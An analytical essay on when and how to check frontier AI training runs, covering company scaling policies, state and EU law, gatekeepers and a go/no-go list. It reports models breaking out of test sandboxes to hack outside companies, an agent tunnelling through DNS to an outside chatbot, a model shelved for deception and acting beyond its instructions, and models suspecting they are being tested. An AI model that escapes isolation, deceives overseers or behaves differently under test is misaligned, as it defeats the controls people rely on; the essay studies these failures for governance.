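The developer does better by going ahead, whatever the rival does. Both companies reason this way, so neither delays, although each would be $36 million better off if both delayed. A rule that binds both companies would help, but a promise by one doesn't. How well this describes the real industry depends on how many customers would leave during a short delay. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

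The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards. Williams and Freund report this as another of the company's justifications. The problem is real, but it is at least as strong a reason to give the decision to someone outside the company as to drop the pause.

The thresholds also turned out to be vague. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it is. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

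Critics reply that the promise was valuable because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. In their view, a pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger serious, and a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, and they think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

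They still mildly favour the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had already made every commitment conditional. They think an honest account of what the company will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep, and they value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only the company's staff can use. But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, so whether the change does good will depend on how the company and its rivals behave.

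### A threshold crossed and a run delayed

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made clear that the company could still choose to pause. The policy's web page still listed version 3.4, dated 8 July, as current when Anthropic last updated the page on 2 December.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development of "highly capable" models under conditions that depend on competitors. The term roughly means models that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. The policy does not require a delay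 if competitors are close and lack strong safeguards.

The threshold for "highly capable" has moved several times. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. The company clarified the definition in April and changed it again in July, saying it had been hard to put into practice.

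On 10 November, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

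The declaration fits Anthropic's claim that a company will be more candid when a declaration doesn't force it to stop. It could also reflect the disclosure duties of a company selling shares. Either way, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's own thresholds and its board approves them, whereas a chip designer can't edit the foundry's rule file.

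Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to give staff time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees onto safety and security work, having already moved dozens. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

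This is close to a pre-run gate, except that Anthropic hasn't said what would count as enough progress, so outsiders can't tell whether the run has passed. The delay does show that a leading developer thought it could afford to wait this long. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected heavy losses, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other company will do the same.

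### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are. For AI that improves itself, one sign of "Critical" is that the model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

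The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* attaches security measures to each of its "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For abilities that could speed up AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale use inside the company. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to halt development, and it warns that one company's security measures achieve much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

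These frameworks all depend on tests of an existing model, perhaps only a checkpoint, and none requires anyone to approve a training recipe. A test result can still stop the next run, as it would have under Anthropic's original policy, but a new model that gains a dangerous ability in one large step could complete its whole training run between tests.

### What the law requires before training

Most laws on frontier AI apply above a threshold number of training operations, which is 10^26 in California and 10^25 in the European Union. By the formula used earlier, with 25% utilisation and processors at $2 an hour, runs at those thresholds would cost about $225 million and $22 million. Marin's largest run, at 2.5 × 10^24 operations, falls below both.

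| Law | Before training, or when it starts | Later |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Protection against theft, a way to shut the run down, a written safety protocol, a responsible senior person | Assessment before use or release, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audits |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework | A report at each release, summaries of the risk from internal use, incident reports within 15 days |
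| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | A published safety framework | Incident reports, and independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice to the European Commission, a safety framework, security for the weights | Tests during development, full assessment and a report before release |

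SB 1047 went furthest. As introduced in February 2024, the bill would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability. Developers who could would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The check depended on forecasting the finished model's abilities, and such forecasts often fail.

The legislature removed this test before passing the bill. The final text required precautions that a developer could have in place on the first day, including the ability to halt training. The developer had to explain in a written protocol how it would avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. An inspector could have checked that the protocol existed and that the shutdown worked, but not that the protocol would succeed.

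Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on cost and size, regardless of how they were used, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The duty covers developers that have started training a frontier model, even if they haven't finished, but the framework's main decision points are release and extensive internal use. A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to begin a run. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, so a promise about training could become enforceable if the company included it in the framework. Anthropic meets such laws through a separate compliance document, so a promise in its scaling policy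 isn't automatically enforceable in this way.

The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the amended law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An annual audit may come after several training runs have finished.

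European law has the most detailed rules on training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers usually know this before the run begins because they have to reserve the computers. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to finish a safety framework within four weeks of the notice, run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and continue developing the model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

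That last duty resembles Anthropic's old promise, except that a regulator can ask questions about it. But the company still makes the judgement and doesn't need the Commission's approval to start. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the underlying law up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States also briefly had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

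### The case for and against regulating training

A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent theft or internal accidents, and it may also fail to stop a model that behaves well because it knows people are testing it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that a sufficiently capable agent trained to plan over long periods would have reason to deceive its testers, so no test could show that it was safe. They therefore propose a stronger rule, under which governments would ban developers from building such agents and would control the computing needed to build them.

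The argument is persuasive for systems that fit the description. Apollo Research's experiments with OpenAI's o3 give it some support, since they showed a model acting on its beliefs about what its grader rewarded. But the researchers learned this by studying checkpoints from a real training run. The people drafting a ban on training would instead have to decide from the training recipe alone which systems are too dangerous to test.

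A common rule would also solve the problem in the table of delays, because no company would lose customers to a rival that went ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and in the second essay he proposes legislation that includes limits on the pace of development. One such limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models, and Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap from October that treats the speed of research and the safety of any one model as separate problems.

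Opponents point out that such rules have to define which runs they cover. If algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year, in three years a developer could get the results of a 10^26 run from about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, only about 1.5 times as many as Marin used. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability would therefore have to fall every year and would soon cover universities and small companies, while one meant to catch only the most capable models would have to rise. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve attention, and other evidence to decide which safeguards those models need. That seems right, since the number of operations is one of the few things an outsider can check before a run.

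A rule on training also stops the research that would show whether a model is dangerous, and it prevents everything useful the model would have done. It may favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. It may also move training to other countries, although a developer can't easily move a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars.

Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the whole proposal because of its source. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. This is a fair reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

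### Who could play the foundry's part

A foundry is well placed to enforce its layout rules because it receives the whole layout, has a written standard, loses money on bad wafers and can refuse to make the chip. Nobody in a position to check an AI developer has all four of these advantages.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could see | What it could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customer, number of processors, length of the run, network traffic | Computing | Earns money from the run, and can't see the recipe |
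| Auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Its signature | The developer often chooses and pays it |
| Government | Anything the law lets it demand | Permission to train | Lacks staff and an agreed standard |
| Another country | Records from declared data centres | Its own continued restraint | Can't sample hidden processors |

**Cloud providers** have the clearest power to stop a run, because they can switch off the computers. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could identify customers who train very large models, keep records, and enforce a government's decisions. Providers could often recognise a large training run from the number of processors and the traffic between them, without reading the customer's code or data. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify such customers and keep the ability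 to shut down the computers those customers used.

However, a provider would learn only that a run was large, not whether the developer had filtered the data or protected its graders. Its motives are also the reverse of the foundry's, since it earns rent for every hour of the run and loses nothing if the model is dangerous. Some providers own shares in the developers they serve. Others compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus processors from xAI, which would gain if Anthropic's training stopped. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could refuse it. A provider is therefore better suited to carrying out somebody else's decision than to making one.

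**Auditors** can inspect the training recipe itself. For example, they could confirm before a run that the code and data match the approved plan, or that no grader sees the model's reasoning. Whether their findings matter depends on when they arrive and what the developer does with them. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The policy lists earlier review as a goal.

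For METR's review, Anthropic provided a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data, and METR publicly disagreed with the company on one point. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing parts mattered to METR's conclusions. That makes it hard to hide a bad finding completely, although METR had no power to stop anything.

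Amodei has also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They could watch a run as it happens, which is useful because a run changes from week to week. To hold a gate, they would also need protection from dismissal and a law or contract that required the company to stop the run when they objected.

**Governments** could supply that power. A regulator could demand the recipe, the results of trial runs and the developer's forecasts, and it could forbid the run. It would need staff who can understand these materials, and AI companies want to hire the same people. It would also need a standard to apply. Without one, it might refuse too much for fear of blame, or approve everything for fear of holding back its country's industry.

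American federal policy has so far left the decision with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

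Countries might check one another's training runs under a treaty. Shavit (2023) sketches a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI processor would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of processors, and the developer would have to account for every fingerprint by producing the records of an approved run. The inspectors could then repeat parts of that run to check that the records were genuine.

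Inspectors can check a small sample of processors. Suppose a country declares a million processors and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 150 at random, the chance that they miss all of the processors used in the run is 0.98^150, or about 5%. But this calculation covers only declared processors. Catching a run in a hidden data centre would require a reliable record of where every advanced chip went after it left the factory. Such a record is possible because a few companies make nearly all of these chips, but it would have to start before the chips were dispersed.

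Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale training with confidence, but many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attempt to cheat. Inspectors could use these methods to confirm that a run stayed below an agreed size or used approved data, but not that the resulting model was safe. Under a treaty that required safe models, each country would therefore have to trust the other's claims.

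## Where gates belong in AI development

Reviewers at a later gate have more evidence to judge, but more harm can happen before the check. The table compares five points at which a developer could stop for a check, using the earlier example of a $500 million, 100-day training run.

| Gate | Evidence by then | Money spent | Harm already possible | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
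| Before the run | Data, code, graders, trial runs, earlier models | Most of the research budget, but none of the $500 million | Only from trial runs and earlier models | The whole plan |
| At checkpoints | Loss, tests of the partly trained model, records of its actions | $5 million for each day so far | Theft of the weights, break-ins by a model training with tools | The training, but not a theft or a break-in |
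| Before internal use | Tests of the finished or nearly finished model | About $500 million | The same, with a more capable model | The model, by retraining or deleting it |
| Before release through a controlled service | Outside tests, records of staff use | The same, plus weeks of testing | Leaks and damage inside the company | Staff access, but not leaked secrets |
| Before publishing weights | Months of customers' use | The same, plus running costs, less revenue | Misuse by customers | The service and its filters, but nothing once the weights are public |

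Checks at several points are an old idea. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

The checkpoint row covers two kinds of training with different dangers. In pre-training, the model only predicts text, so the main danger is theft of the model. In much of the reinforcement learning that follows, the model runs programs and uses tools, and a mistake in its training environment can give it access to real computers. The start of reinforcement learning is a good place for a gate because the developer has a base model to test and has not yet given it tools.

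OpenAI has moved towards a gate at this point. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment, according to its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The announcement didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

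### Harm during training and tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but the models could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated by writing files there. The models also used the service to reach the internet, and from there they got into Hugging Face's systems. The package service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

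Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a release gate would never have applied to it.

A smaller escape followed on 20 September. An agent working on a training task found a gap in the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent places.

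Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

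The models behaved badly in these cases, but at OpenAI and Anthropic they also had a way out through the computer network. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior from its training recipe, but engineers can inspect the network before the run starts and try to break out of it themselves.

### Precautions that have to precede the run

A thief needs only one successful copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the company limits all traffic leaving the storage system to 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy takes more than seven months, and staff have time to notice. (The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the company has to control physical access too.)

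A developer could add this protection a few weeks late, because the weights from the first days of a run are worth little to anyone. But the weights become more valuable every day and good security takes time to build, so the start of the run is the last convenient deadline. Anthropic delayed its next run by at least six weeks partly for this reason.

Isolation also has to be in place before training begins, because a developer can't undo a break-in. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and 日本時事新聞 both describe three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs can do, a virtual machine separates them from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

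OpenAI had to rebuild much of this during its research. In August it wrote that the work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still paused until engineers could move them. Monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use. A developer that prepares all this before a run can use its processors for other work in the meantime.

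The developer also has to decide who can stop the run. OpenAI can now stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the switch fails, the output also stops.

On 20 September, the delay came from the people deciding whether to pause. A rule OpenAI published in August gave staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert was false. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. If the DNS alert had the highest priority, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

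OpenAI published new guidelines eight days after the escape. They require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. This rule would not have helped on 20 September, when a person responded within minutes and the job kept running. It would be safer to stop the job automatically unless a named person clears the alert by a deadline.

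The guidelines also require a dissent report before a run starts or continues. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes the report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company's leadership reject an advisory group's recommendations. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

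They also need to know in advance which findings should stop the run, such as the model reaching the internet, trying to copy its own weights, or passing an agreed score on a hacking test. A team that waits until it sees the result can usually think of a reason to continue. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific precautions at each one, and be prepared to pause if the precautions are not in place.

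### A go/no-go list

The numbers in this list are illustrative, and a developer could reasonably choose others.

| Item | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Testers with an ordinary employee's access spend two weeks trying to copy out a dummy file the size of the model, and fail |
| Isolation | Testers, helped by the company's strongest current model, find no route to the internet, even after engineers switch off any one barrier |
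| Monitoring | The monitor flags 59 out of 59 planted violations within 15 minutes |
| Power to stop | In an unannounced drill, one authorised person halts every job in the run within a minute |
| Findings that stop the run | A signed list names each finding, the person who acts on it and the people who can approve a restart |
| Recipe | The code and data match the approved version, and no grader receives the model's reasoning |
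| Tests during the run | Each test for a dangerous ability works on the previous model and has a scheduled date |
| Objections | Someone outside the team has written the case against the run, the team has answered it, and nobody with a veto objects |

A monitor that caught only 95% of such violations would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of the violations its testers thought of, but it provides no evidence about other violations.

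An inspector can check every item without forecasting how safe the finished model will be. If an item fails, the run should wait unless a named person waives it in writing. As with a chip, the waiver should cover one exact version. A developer that later gives the model a new tool, network connection or reward should repeat the checks that the change affects. Lowering the learning rate would not normally require repeating any checks.

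### The step into internal use

The danger changes again when staff start using the model in their work. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. A harmful model could leak secrets or put a hidden fault into the software that trains its successor, and deleting the model afterwards would not remove the fault.

Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work with Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

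After training ends and before staff start using the model, a developer has its first chance to test the complete model and its last chance to do so before the model can affect the company's own systems. The developer should therefore judge the model most strictly at this point rather than at release. It can use the extra weeks before release for outside tests and for studying the alerts raised during staff use.

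### Does money already spent force a release?

One argument for an early gate is that a developer that has spent $500 million on a model will release it whatever the tests find. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports experiments on this kind of pressure. Arkes and Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, but not in the second. They also asked people whether a company should go ahead with a research project on an aircraft after a rival had brought out a better one. About 85% said yes when the company had already spent most of the budget, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing.

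Personal responsibility makes the effect stronger. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students divided a further $20 million of research money between two parts of a company, one of which had been chosen earlier and had then done badly. They gave that part about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves, and about $9 million if they believed somebody else had. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) reports a similar pattern at 132 Californian banks over nine years. Bad loans were more likely to be written off after senior managers had left.

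The sunk cost effect is not always easy to find. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people hunt for treasure in a computer game and found only small, inconsistent effects. None of these experiments involved a company deciding whether to release a dangerous product.

A developer can also feel pressure to release even if it reasons correctly. Suppose a company expects to earn $600 million from a model, and expects the model's dangers to cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it knew this before a $500 million run, it would expect to lose $100 million and would not start. After the run, releasing the model brings in $400 million more than shelving it. The remaining cost of training falls below $400 million on day 20, so a company that learned of the dangers after that would still finish the run.

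Some of this shift is reasonable, because neither the company nor society can recover the money already spent, and a useful model may be worth releasing once it exists. Still, the shift makes a danger found early more likely to change the decision. This helps only if the company can find the danger early, and most dangers of this kind show up only in tests of the model.

Decisions at a gate before the run are also subject to pressure to proceed. By then the company has spent most of its research budget, hired its staff and signed contracts for its data centres. The people who designed the training recipe will want to see it used.

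A developer can reduce the pressure to continue a run without moving the gate. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people put less money into a failing project when they had set a minimum target beforehand. The studies of business students and banks suggest that it also helps to give the decision to somebody who did not approve the run. Both measures are cheap and work at any of the five gates.

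### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

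The fault was closely tied to the model's main attraction. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. A company under heavy pressure to release could have described the same persistence as a feature.

The decision disproves the claim that a developer will always release a model it has paid for, but it can't show how often developers hold back a failing model. A company that shelved one in every ten failing models and released the other nine would eventually produce the same headline, and outsiders might never learn that the nine had failed.

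The pressure may also have been unusually weak. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong model to sell. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when public concern about safety was intense. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November, so it lost weeks rather than a whole product. A company that had to write off its only new model might decide differently.

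GPT-6 Astra itself is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed the model's development to put the right safeguards in place. Astra went on sale about a month later. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the safeguards were ready by then or OpenAI settled for less.

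The quick arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra also leaves unclear whether OpenAI corrected the deception or trained the model until it passed the tests that its predecessor had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests, including some that nobody had used while fixing the problem.

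### When the model suspects a test

Even a gate that examines a complete model has a serious weakness, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

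A model can raise this possibility and still behave as it would otherwise, so the figure doesn't show that the model was pretending. But it leaves testers with few cases for comparison. If they ran 1,000 cases at that rate, the model would raise the possibility in all but 40. If it behaved well in all 40, they could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such cases. That estimate also assumes that the 40 are typical, but they may be the ones least like a test.

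METR also found Anthropic's wider evidence insufficient. In October 2026 it reviewed the section of the company's July Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

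OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limitations. Replaying records of real work may make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, since an ordinary programming job looks less like a test than an invented moral dilemma does.

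These weaknesses are a reason for precautions that work when the tests are wrong, such as isolation, monitoring and a gradual release. They are less of a reason to move the judgement to an earlier gate, because the evidence is even weaker before the run.

### From a controlled service to published weights

A controlled service can reveal problems that tests are likely to miss. A fault that occurs once in ten million requests has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test questions, but it would occur about once a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day. The developer can then tighten its filters or withdraw the model. OpenAI also searches for misuse across several accounts at once, because an attacker may split a suspicious task into requests that each look harmless.

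The developer loses these options when it publishes the weights, so the last gate should be the strictest about misuse. Testers should first remove the model's safeguards through further training, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Several months of controlled use would give them more evidence, which a developer gives up if it publishes the weights on the day of release.

A drawback of waiting is that researchers and small companies get the weights later. If a model is clearly no more capable in any dangerous subject than models whose weights are already public, the wait would prevent little harm, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could use one of those models instead.
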